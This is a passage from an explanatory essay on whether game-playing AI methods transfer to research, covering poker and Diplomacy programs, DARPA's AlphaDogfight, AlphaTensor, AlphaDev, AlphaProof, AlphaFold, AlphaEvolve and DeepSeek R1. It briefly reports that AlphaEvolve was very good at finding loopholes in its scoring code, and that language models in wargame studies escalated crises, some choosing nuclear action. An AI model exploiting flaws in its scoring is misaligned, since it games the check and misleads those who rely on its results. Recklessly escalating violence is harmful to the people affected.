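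Poker programs find such frequencies for the whole game using counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, after each hand, calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative action. It adds up these "regrets" over many hands and chooses actions with higher totals more often. In a two-player game, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, combined this approach with further calculation during play and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals in 2019 at six-player poker, where the guarantee of approaching an equilibrium no longer holds.

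In Diplomacy, players also have to negotiate. Seven players talk in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. Self-play alone works poorly here, because a program trained only against itself may settle on habits that people don't share. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, learned from human games and the messages in them. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation, and planned moves for itself that were strong but still fairly close to how people play. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed those that made no sense or would harm Cicero's position. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once, which is very good but not superhuman.

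### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose eight teams to build AI pilots for simulated one-on-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory ran the contest, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. On August 20, 2020, the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's program won 5–0, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

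The scoring rule helps to explain how. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, whose program came second, set it out. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

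which gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The simulator did not model individual shots, so pointing the aircraft accurately was enough. It also gave every program the exact position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) notes that pilots never have such perfect information in real combat. DeMay and colleagues designed Banger's headset to show him matching information, but he still had to read it and act on it.

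Heron's program used these conditions to fly straight at its opponent and fire as the two aircraft met. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would cross the scoring range in about 1.4 seconds. The program adjusted its controls around ten times a second, so it could correct its aim about 14 times in that time, while a person with a reaction time of a quarter of a second could respond five times. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing programs, describes the head-on shot as difficult and says fighter pilots don't typically use it. Banger survived the opening passes only in the last round, by manoeuvring hard to draw out the fight, and he lost that round too.

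The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's elite F-16 weapons course 5–0, and also took aggressive head-on shots. Yet Heron's AI had just beaten it by 16 kills to 4. When a clearly weaker AI has the same perfect record against a human expert, the conditions of the contest probably account for much of the margin. Dan Javorsek, DARPA's program manager, told The Next Web (2020) that the AI might even have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator.

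### From the simulator to the aircraft

DARPA next moved AI pilots to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. On their first flights in December 2022, they fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

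The aircraft's software let an AI pilot send commands as if it were still flying the simulated model. Even so, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, reprogramming the AI almost every day, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. They also relied on "safety trips", limits meant to prevent collisions and other dangerous actions. The pilots on board found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*. The 2020 contest had rewarded this aggression. Engineers added a limit on closing speed that depended on the distance to the target, and retrained the AI with it.

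In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came nose to nose within 2,000 feet of each other. Officials would not tell Defense One (2024) who won. The president of Shield AI, which had bought Heron, told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but he did not say against whom or under what conditions. The public therefore can't tell whether the advantage Heron's program had in 2020 carried over outside the simulator. But the information advantage partly did, because the AI relied more heavily on simulated target data until later flights connected it to a live airborne sensor, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

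Engineers can now update the AI much faster. In missile-evasion tests on the same aircraft, they used what they learned in flight to correct the AI's training, and developed and tested updates within hours (The Aviationist, 2026).

Swift, a drone-racing system that University of Zurich researchers described in Nature in 2023, has a public score. It flew a small racing drone through a course of gates, using only an onboard camera and motion sensors, and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift learned to fly in a simulator that did not quite match the real drone. The team therefore flew the drone, recorded where its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added models of these errors to the simulator, and continued training. Swift's 60% win rate is much less lopsided than Heron's 5–0, and its human opponents coped better with crashes and changes in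 lighting. But its performance in the physical world was superhuman, or close to it.

### Language models in wargames

Researchers have also put general-purpose language models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models acted as national leaders while another language model described the consequences of their decisions. All five initially escalated the conflict, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes a crisis simulation by Payne in which models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

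These experiments don't measure skill the way a dogfight does, because nobody knows the right decision in an imaginary crisis. A "successful" policy may only be one that another language model predicted would work, and escalation isn't always a mistake. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores models on legal risk and moral harm instead, which comes closer to judging the quality of a decision, but someone still has to choose the standard.

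Consistency is easier to test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues showing that models' decisions change when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again. If a minor change of wording can reverse a decision to attack, the decision was not well founded, even if it was right. The dogfight programs pursued a high score very reliably, but the score left out much of what a pilot has to weigh, such as whether a head-on pass is worth the risk of a collision.

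### How close is this to research?

No study appears to have tested whether skill at strategy games or simulated combat predicts research ability, so we can only compare those tasks with the tasks involved in research.

Strategy games and scientific research involve different kinds of uncertainty. A poker opponent's two hidden cards are one of 1,225 possible pairs, and an unseen StarCraft army is made up of units the game's designers defined. A program can learn how likely each possibility is. Scientists often lack a complete list of possible explanations, and a discovery may be an explanation nobody had thought of.

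Both also require long plans. OpenAI Five shows that a program can learn to make them, but it learned by playing an enormous number of complete games. In an early version of AlphaStar's training, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Berner and colleagues suggest that their approach could solve any two-team contest that a computer can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. But a laboratory can't repeat a five-year project even ten times to learn which early decisions were good.

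People on the X-62A and Swift projects did something very like research when they noticed that their simulators were wrong, worked out how, and corrected them. The AI in each project then trained on the corrected version.

Winning a game does not require new knowledge, though it may produce some. Diego Schwimer, a StarCraft professional, told DeepMind that AlphaStar's unusual play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored. But AlphaStar's training reward did not depend on whether a strategy was new, and it even included a penalty for straying too far from the way humans play.

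## What has AlphaZero's method discovered in mathematics and science?

People can design a game in which a record score is itself new knowledge, whereas AlphaStar received no reward for inventing a new strategy. Researchers at DeepMind defined legal moves and a score for problems in mathematics and computing, then trained programs on them with AlphaZero's core loop, in which a network guides a tree search and learns from what the search finds. Three programs built this way test the method claim directly. AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev for faster ways to sort numbers, and AlphaProof for mathematical proofs.

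### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the commonest jobs that computers do. Suppose the first of two 2×2 matrices has entries a1 to a4, numbered from left to right and top to bottom, and the second has entries b1 to b4. The entries of the answer are:

c1 = a1·b1 + a2·b3

c2 = a1·b2 + a2·b4

c3 = a3·b1 + a4·b3

c4 = a3·b2 + a4·b4

This is the method that schools teach, and it takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

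m1 = (a1 + a4)·(b1 + b4)

m2 = (a3 + a4)·b1

m3 = a1·(b2 − b4)

m4 = a4·(b3 − b1)

m5 = (a1 + a2)·b4

m6 = (a3 − a1)·(b1 + b2)

m7 = (a2 − a4)·(b3 + b4)

The answer is then c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7, c2 = m3 + m5, c3 = m2 + m4 and c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6. In c2, for instance, the two terms in a1·b4 cancel, which leaves the correct value, a1·b2 + a2·b4. Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, but it takes less work overall for large matrices. A programmer can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block as a single entry, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them.

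Mathematicians had long described such shortcuts using a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned that description into a single-player game. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor measures 4×4×4, with one dimension each for the a's, the b's and the c's. It has a 1 wherever the product of an a and a b contributes to a c, and a 0 everywhere else. For example, a1·b1 contributes to c1, so there is a 1 at position (a1, b1, c1). The tensor has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the school method.

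A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The list u determines how to combine the a's, v determines how to combine the b's, and w determines which c's receive the product. The player subtracts from the current array a new array whose entry at position (i, j, k) is u_i × v_j × w_k. The player loses one point per move and tries to reach an array of zeros. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a game that reaches all zeros in seven moves gives a correct algorithm with seven multiplications. The school method corresponds to a game of eight moves, each of which changes a single 1 to 0.

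Strassen's m1, played as the first move, raises the number of non-zero entries in the array from eight to twelve. It combines a1 with a4 and b1 with b4, and contributes to c1 and c4, so all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1) and the simple array has eight 1s. Subtracting it removes two 1s from the starting array, at (a1, b1, c1) and (a4, b4, c4), but puts a −1 in six places that held 0. A player who judged positions by counting non-zero entries would reject the move, yet Strassen's other six moves reduce the array to all zeros. As in chess, it helps to look ahead or to judge which positions are promising, and AlphaZero's method does both.

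### What AlphaTensor found

The school method uses 64 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices. Strassen's method uses 7 × 7 = 49, by treating each matrix as four 2×2 blocks and applying the same method again to multiply the blocks. AlphaTensor found a method that uses 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Nobody had improved on 49 in the half-century since Strassen. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks within blocks. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications, Strassen's 282 million and AlphaTensor's 229 million.

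The 47-multiplication method does not work in ordinary arithmetic, where AlphaTensor only matched the existing count of 49, although it found more than 14,000 non-equivalent methods that do so. It did reduce the count in ordinary arithmetic for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined its algorithms for small matrices to improve the known results for more than 70 larger sizes.

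They also changed the score to reward algorithms that ran quickly on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms were 8.5% faster than the usual implementation on an Nvidia graphics processor and 10.3% faster on a TPU, Google's AI chip, according to the newsletter article *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*.

In one of AlphaTensor's results, people generalised from examples the program had found. Fawzi and colleagues used it to look for efficient ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries on either side of the diagonal are equal and opposite. It found methods for sizes 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in them, extended it to every size n and proved that it always works. The general method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, or 54 for n = 10. For large matrices, that is about half as many as earlier methods took.

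AlphaTensor started without any known algorithm for multiplying matrices, but its designers built a good deal of mathematics into it. Google DeepMind (2022) acknowledges that the problem "significantly departs from traditional games". Most interesting cases offer more than a trillion moves at each step, so the network samples moves instead of scoring them all. The team restricted the numbers in each move to a few values, usually the integers from −2 to 2. They designed the network to ignore the order of the array's rows and columns, because the order doesn't affect how many moves a solution needs. They also rewrote each problem in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent forms, since a solution to any of them solves the original.

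AlphaTensor's largest departure from AlphaZero was training on five million solved examples. Finding the moves that reduce an array to zero is hard, but it is easy to work backwards by choosing moves at random and adding up their arrays. AlphaTensor learned both by imitating these solutions and by playing its own games, which worked much better than either alone.

AlphaZero needed a new network for each game, but AlphaTensor used one network for every matrix size up to five. Fawzi and colleagues found that training on some sizes improved its results on others. This is a modest form of transfer, since all the tasks were versions of the same problem.

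### A simpler search catches up

Fawzi and colleagues published their results on October 5, 2022. Kauers and Moosbauer replied the same month with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$* (2022). They started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 and transformed it step by step into one that needs 95. They used the same technique, starting from the school method, to find a different 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices.

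Their technique needs no neural network. It finds two multiplications that share a factor and rearranges them without changing the answer. In the 2×2 case, the school method adds a1·b1 to c1 and a1·b2 to c2. A "flip" instead adds a1·b1 to both c1 and c2, and adds a1·(b2 − b1) to c2. This still takes two multiplications and gives the same c1 and c2. After many random flips, one of the factors sometimes becomes zero, and that multiplication disappears. Later versions occasionally split one multiplication into two, which helps the search escape dead ends.

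*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that performs more than a billion such steps a second on a single graphics processor. Starting from the school method, it reached 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, which is still the record, in all ten runs, after about 40 seconds on average. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, flip searches have reduced AlphaTensor's 96 to 93, and they also produced the records for 6×6 and 7×7. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) adds 23 algorithms that are more efficient than Strassen's when applied repeatedly to large matrices. In ordinary arithmetic, *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) cites a 2025 algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's best.

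It is somewhat unfair to compare forty seconds on one processor with AlphaTensor's week of training on dozens of chips, because Medley and colleagues had a newer chip and four more years of other people's ideas, and AlphaTensor was learning to handle many matrix sizes at once. Kauers and Moosbauer also knew that 47 was possible, which gave them a reason to keep looking, and they needed AlphaTensor's solution as the starting point for their 5×5 record. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) notes that Fawzi and colleagues did not report how long the trained program had to run to find its algorithms, so nobody can compare the total computation used.

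AlphaTensor discovered something that specialists did not know. But its success is weak evidence for AlphaZero's method in particular, because flip search, which rearranges algorithms at random, found an equally good algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices within weeks. Fawzi and colleagues' claim that AlphaTensor could explore a much larger space of algorithms than conventional search was fair for the searches of the time, but flip search soon overtook AlphaTensor. Perhaps AlphaTensor's lasting contribution was to show that the old records could be beaten.

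### AlphaDev and the sorting library

AlphaDev addressed a more practical problem, finding faster sorting routines. Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort three, four or five numbers, so a small saving in one of these adds up. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing such a routine as a single-player game. Each move adds one low-level processor instruction, such as one that copies a value or compares two. After each move, the game runs the unfinished program on test sequences and rewards correct output. It also rewards short programs or, in some experiments, fast ones.

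| Numbers to sort | Instructions, best human version | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

One of AlphaDev's savings removes an instruction from the standard routine for sorting three numbers. The routine calculates the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. For lists of up to four numbers, the human version checked the length and called a separate routine for each case. AlphaDev instead sorted the first three numbers and then, if there was a fourth, used a simplified routine to put it in place.

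The large reductions in the lower half of the table did not speed up the programs by as much, because a program that handles several lengths does not run every instruction each time. When Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded measured speed instead, AlphaDev's programs for varying lengths ran 4% to 6% faster than the human versions.

The team translated AlphaDev's sorting routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and the maintainers of a widely used standard library accepted them. The new code was up to 70% faster for lists of five and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The 70% gain probably came more from a known technique than from AlphaDev's discoveries. The five-number routine added to the library had 43 instructions, only three fewer than the best human version. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain partly to avoiding branches (if–else decisions), which programmers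 already knew how to do when sorting short lists.

AlphaDev provides better evidence than AlphaTensor that the method itself mattered, because Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with another search method. They adapted a leading random search, which makes small changes to a program and usually keeps those that help, and gave it at least as much computing power and time. Starting from an empty program, the random search could not match AlphaDev. Starting from a nearly optimal human program, it equalled AlphaDev on inputs of fixed length with less computation, but its programs for inputs of varying length were slower. The random search examined up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. AlphaDev's advantage was therefore greatest without a good starting program, or when a program's length was a poor guide to its speed. The same team built AlphaDev and its competitor,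 so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

The team also showed by brute force that 17 is the minimum number of instructions needed to sort three numbers, given the instructions the game allowed. The search took more than three days, and the same approach is infeasible for four or more numbers.

People had chosen sorting, decided which instructions to include and written rules to exclude pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row. They also built a service that timed programs on many machines. Much of this work carried over when the team gave AlphaDev a different task, decoding numbers in Google's format for storing and sending data. For single values, AlphaDev found a routine about three times as fast as the human one. The verifier was weaker for this task because the team tested candidates on 80 inputs chosen to represent common uses. Passing those tests is good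 evidence that a program works but falls well short of a proof.

### AlphaProof and the olympiad

In AlphaProof the verifier is Lean, a proof assistant. The position is a list of known facts and goals still to prove, and a move is a line of text, called a tactic, that Lean tries to carry out. Suppose the goal is to show that some prime number is larger than n. A good first move is to consider p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n. The program must still prove each step in Lean. As in AlphaTensor, the program loses a point for each move, which favors short proofs.

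A Go program can reach any position it needs to practise by playing from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting position. Training AlphaProof therefore required a huge supply of problems written in the formal language Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Experts translated about 2,500 by hand, and the team used these to train a version of Gemini that turned about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

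AlphaProof also started with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It began to learn from its own attempts only after this training. For each of the hardest problems, it generated hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying the original again.

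In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, which met the silver-medal standard and was one point short of gold. AlphaProof earned 21 points by solving two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the competition's hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, designed specifically for olympiad geometry, earned the other seven. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

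AlphaProof had help that contestants do not get. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, although in a side experiment the automatic translator successfully translated the three that AlphaProof later solved. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof needed an answer before it could start on the proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidates for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem but only 7% for the hardest. Each proof then took two to three days, far longer than contestants have.

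Other tests by Hubert and colleagues suggest that much of AlphaProof's ability came from its learning loop. On 258 past olympiad problems, the final network solved about 30% with only 300 steps of search, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Additional computation also helped. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of the problems with 12 hours on one TPU for each problem, and 58.3% when it used a thousand times as much computation and could also train on variations of the problems. It still solved only 20% of combinatorics problems, compared with 76% of those in number theory.

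An olympiad proof is not a discovery, and Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also add new ones. They describe teaching a machine mathematical taste as an open problem. A more general system also soon surpassed AlphaProof's olympiad result. An advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026).

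Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, says Deep Think used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, but he calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. The distinction matters when judging how much AlphaZero's method has achieved, because his list of AlphaGo's successors includes two systems that don't keep AlphaZero's core loop: AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaEvolve, a coding system that also found a new way to multiply matrices.

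### What people had to supply

| System | Main human contribution | Verifier | Training | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | A description of the problem as an array, and ways to exploit its symmetries | The array must reach zero | One week, with 64 TPU cores for learning and 1,600 programs playing games | Flip searches equalled its 4×4 result and beat its 5×5 result |
| AlphaDev | A choice of instructions, and rules to exclude pointless ones | Test inputs, and in some cases measured speed | Up to two days, with up to 16 TPU cores and 512 programs playing games | Its three-number routine is already as short as the game allows |
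| AlphaProof | Text, proofs and about a million problems | Lean | About 180,000 TPU-days, including translation of the problems | Deep Think reached gold standard a year later |

None of these games has an opponent, so the method's success outside board games is evidence about closed domains but gives no reason to think that skill at beating an adapting rival helps with research. Without an opponent, self-play no longer supplied a well-matched rival, and developers needed a substitute. AlphaProof's was a program that chose which problems it practised. The program gave priority to problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and less to those AlphaProof always or never solved.

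Researchers had less work to do when others had already done part of the conversion. Fawzi and colleagues could start from a mathematical description that had been in use for decades, and AlphaDev's moves were instructions that a processor could already execute. AlphaProof relied on Lean and its large library of formal mathematics, which volunteers and researchers had spent years writing. The library still lacked many of the concepts needed to state olympiad geometry problems, so another system handled the geometry problem.

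Once a conversion exists, other people can reuse it. In *OpenTensor*, Sun and Li (2024) reproduced AlphaTensor at Fudan University and used it to find efficient algorithms. Reproducing AlphaProof would be harder. Hubert and colleagues say training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

Of the six steps of research, these systems did most of the search for a solution, and an automatic check tested whether it was correct. People chose the problem, decided what would count as a better answer and, in the case of skew-symmetric matrices, turned a few examples into a general theorem. Hassabis similarly distinguishes finding a new strategy for Go from true invention, which in his view would mean creating a game as deep as Go. DeepMind's researchers did something like this on a small scale each time they turned a problem into a game.

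Converting a problem into a game can fail even when the game is easy to describe, as in planning the synthesis of a molecule. A chemist works backwards from the target, replacing it with simpler molecules that could react to form it, until every ingredient can be bought. This would make a good single-player game with proposed reactions as moves, but no program can quickly and reliably check that each reaction will work in a flask, so a chemist would have to run them.

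## Where did the other major AI research results come from?

In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol, Demis Hassabis credited AlphaGo with opening the way to much of DeepMind's later scientific work. He traced AlphaProof, AlphaFold 2, AlphaEvolve and an AI "co-scientist" back to the match. If he means that AlphaGo's method produced them all, the method claim has far more support than AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof alone provide.

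### What AlphaGo could have passed on

The weakest reading is that AlphaGo gave DeepMind the confidence to attempt science. Hassabis says he knew when his team won in Seoul that the technology was ready for scientific problems. In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he called games "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas". There is little reason to doubt this reading, but it is more relevant to DeepMind's motivation than to whether its methods work for science. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes solving scientific problems as Hassabis's goal from the start, so DeepMind would probably have tried protein folding without AlphaGo, though perhaps later.

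The stronger reading is that AlphaGo's algorithm, or a recognisable part of it, produced the scientific results. AlphaGo's network first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible. It then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and a tree search used the network to concentrate on promising moves. AlphaZero later learned without the human games. A system that shares only AlphaGo's use of deep neural networks derives little from AlphaGo, because researchers were already using such networks for many other purposes before 2016.

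### AlphaFold 2 learned from measured proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can measure the shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but one structure may take months or years. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, biologists had placed about 170,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

AlphaFold 2 learned from this archive much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The network took a protein's amino acid sequence and predicted the position of each atom, and training brought its predictions closer to the measured positions. The training did not involve a game or an opponent.

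The network also received the sequences of related proteins from other species, which contain evidence about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 of a chain touch when the protein folds. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 20, a smaller one at position 85 may restore the fit, so the two positions tend to change together across many species. AlphaFold 2 uses such patterns to estimate which parts of the chain are close to each other, then converts the estimates into three-dimensional coordinates. It feeds its prediction back into the network a few times to refine it, but does not compare branching sequences of choices as AlphaZero does.

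DeepMind used a trained version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no known structure, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the measured structures. This looks a little like self-play, except that DeepMind had no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who won each practice game, to check whether the predictions were right. The predictions were useful only because the network had already learned a great deal from real proteins.

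In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a blind test of predicting protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. DeepMind has since predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, and Hassabis says more than three million researchers use the database of these predictions.

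AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence that AI can solve an important scientific problem, but almost no evidence for AlphaZero's method. Hassabis connects it to AlphaGo by saying that AlphaGo had shown it could find its way through a massive search space. Proteins do have an enormous number of possible shapes, but AlphaFold 2 avoided searching through them. It depended instead on decades of expensive laboratory measurements, which a game-playing system doesn't need.

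### AlphaEvolve searches through programs

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a better claim to be a relative of AlphaGo, because it searches and has a score to guide it. A person begins by writing a simple program for the problem and a second program, the verifier, that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a promising program from its collection and puts it into a prompt, along with other programs and their scores.
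2. A Gemini language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The verifier runs the changed program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the program to the collection if it is good enough or usefully different from the others.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a program that searched for algorithms. The program began with random numbers for the lists u, v and w that define each multiplication, then gradually adjusted them until the combined result was close to the correct array. AlphaEvolve rewrote this program, changing, for example, how it chose the starting numbers and how it moved them towards exact values. The verifier gave the highest scores to programs that found a correct algorithm with the fewest multiplications. AlphaEvolve was therefore improving the search method, whereas AlphaTensor had built each algorithm one move at a time.

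One of the resulting programs found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method and the first improvement for complex matrices in 56 years. Applying the new method repeatedly to multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. The saving may disappear in practice for matrices of real numbers, because the method introduces complex numbers, which take longer to multiply.

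AlphaEvolve does not retrain Gemini on what the search finds, so it lacks AlphaZero's central training loop. The improvement accumulates in the collection of programs. When DeepMind's researchers tested which parts of the system mattered, the results were worse without the evolutionary loop and also with only a smaller language model. The model's knowledge of code and mathematics, learned from human text, therefore contributed substantially to the results.

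Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a broader trial, in which Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results with some months of work. The advantage was that one system could cover so many areas. Terence Tao, who took part, has written that AlphaEvolve was very good at finding loopholes in the scoring code, so the mathematicians had to keep tightening it.

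The co-scientist on Hassabis's list resembles a game player more superficially. Its language-model agents propose hypotheses and debate them, and Google's developers use Elo ratings from these debates to rank the hypotheses. But a language model decides which hypothesis wins each debate, so a high rating may only mean that the hypothesis sounds convincing. The agents also compete while answering a question, not during training. In a test at Imperial College London, the system proposed the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing and checking in the laboratory. The rediscovery was impressive, but the evidence that the hypothesis was right came from the researchers' experiments, not the debate.

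### Olympiad gold without a proof assistant

In July 2025 two general language models, an advanced version of Google's Gemini with Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. They read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. AlphaProof had done none of these things. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

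Google said it trained Deep Think with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. The model explored several approaches in parallel before combining them. OpenAI mentioned using general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model was answering. Neither company said exactly what it rewarded or whether it used tree search.

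DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was more open about R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In the simplest version, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are right. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

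A = (reward − average) / standard deviation

This is about 1.73 for the two correct attempts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On problems from an American mathematics contest, the model's accuracy rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

Like AlphaZero, R1 learns from its own attempts, which are scored automatically. This similarity is probably the best support for Hassabis's description of Deep Think as "inspired by AlphaGo". But R1 has no opponent and does not use tree search. DeepSeek's researchers tried the AlphaZero approach and reported that it ran into trouble because text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and they could not train a network to judge partial solutions reliably. Google and OpenAI may have overcome these problems, but R1 shows that a strong reasoning model does not need tree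 search.

Like AlphaGo and unlike AlphaZero, R1 and Deep Think began by learning from people. AlphaGo learned from expert games, while language models learn from much of what people have written.

### Counterexamples and fluids

The problems that language models solved in 2026 had no known solutions, unlike olympiad problems. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If we shrink the grid until five spacings make one unit, each of these points has twelve partners, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total rises to about 6n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids of this sort. For any small positive number ε, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

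The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided the company's Sol model in writing a version in Lean, which allowed the whole proof to be checked by machine. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks, including proofs of some hard number theory theorems that the result depends on. Unlike AlphaProof, the original model therefore appears to have found the argument without Lean confirming each step.

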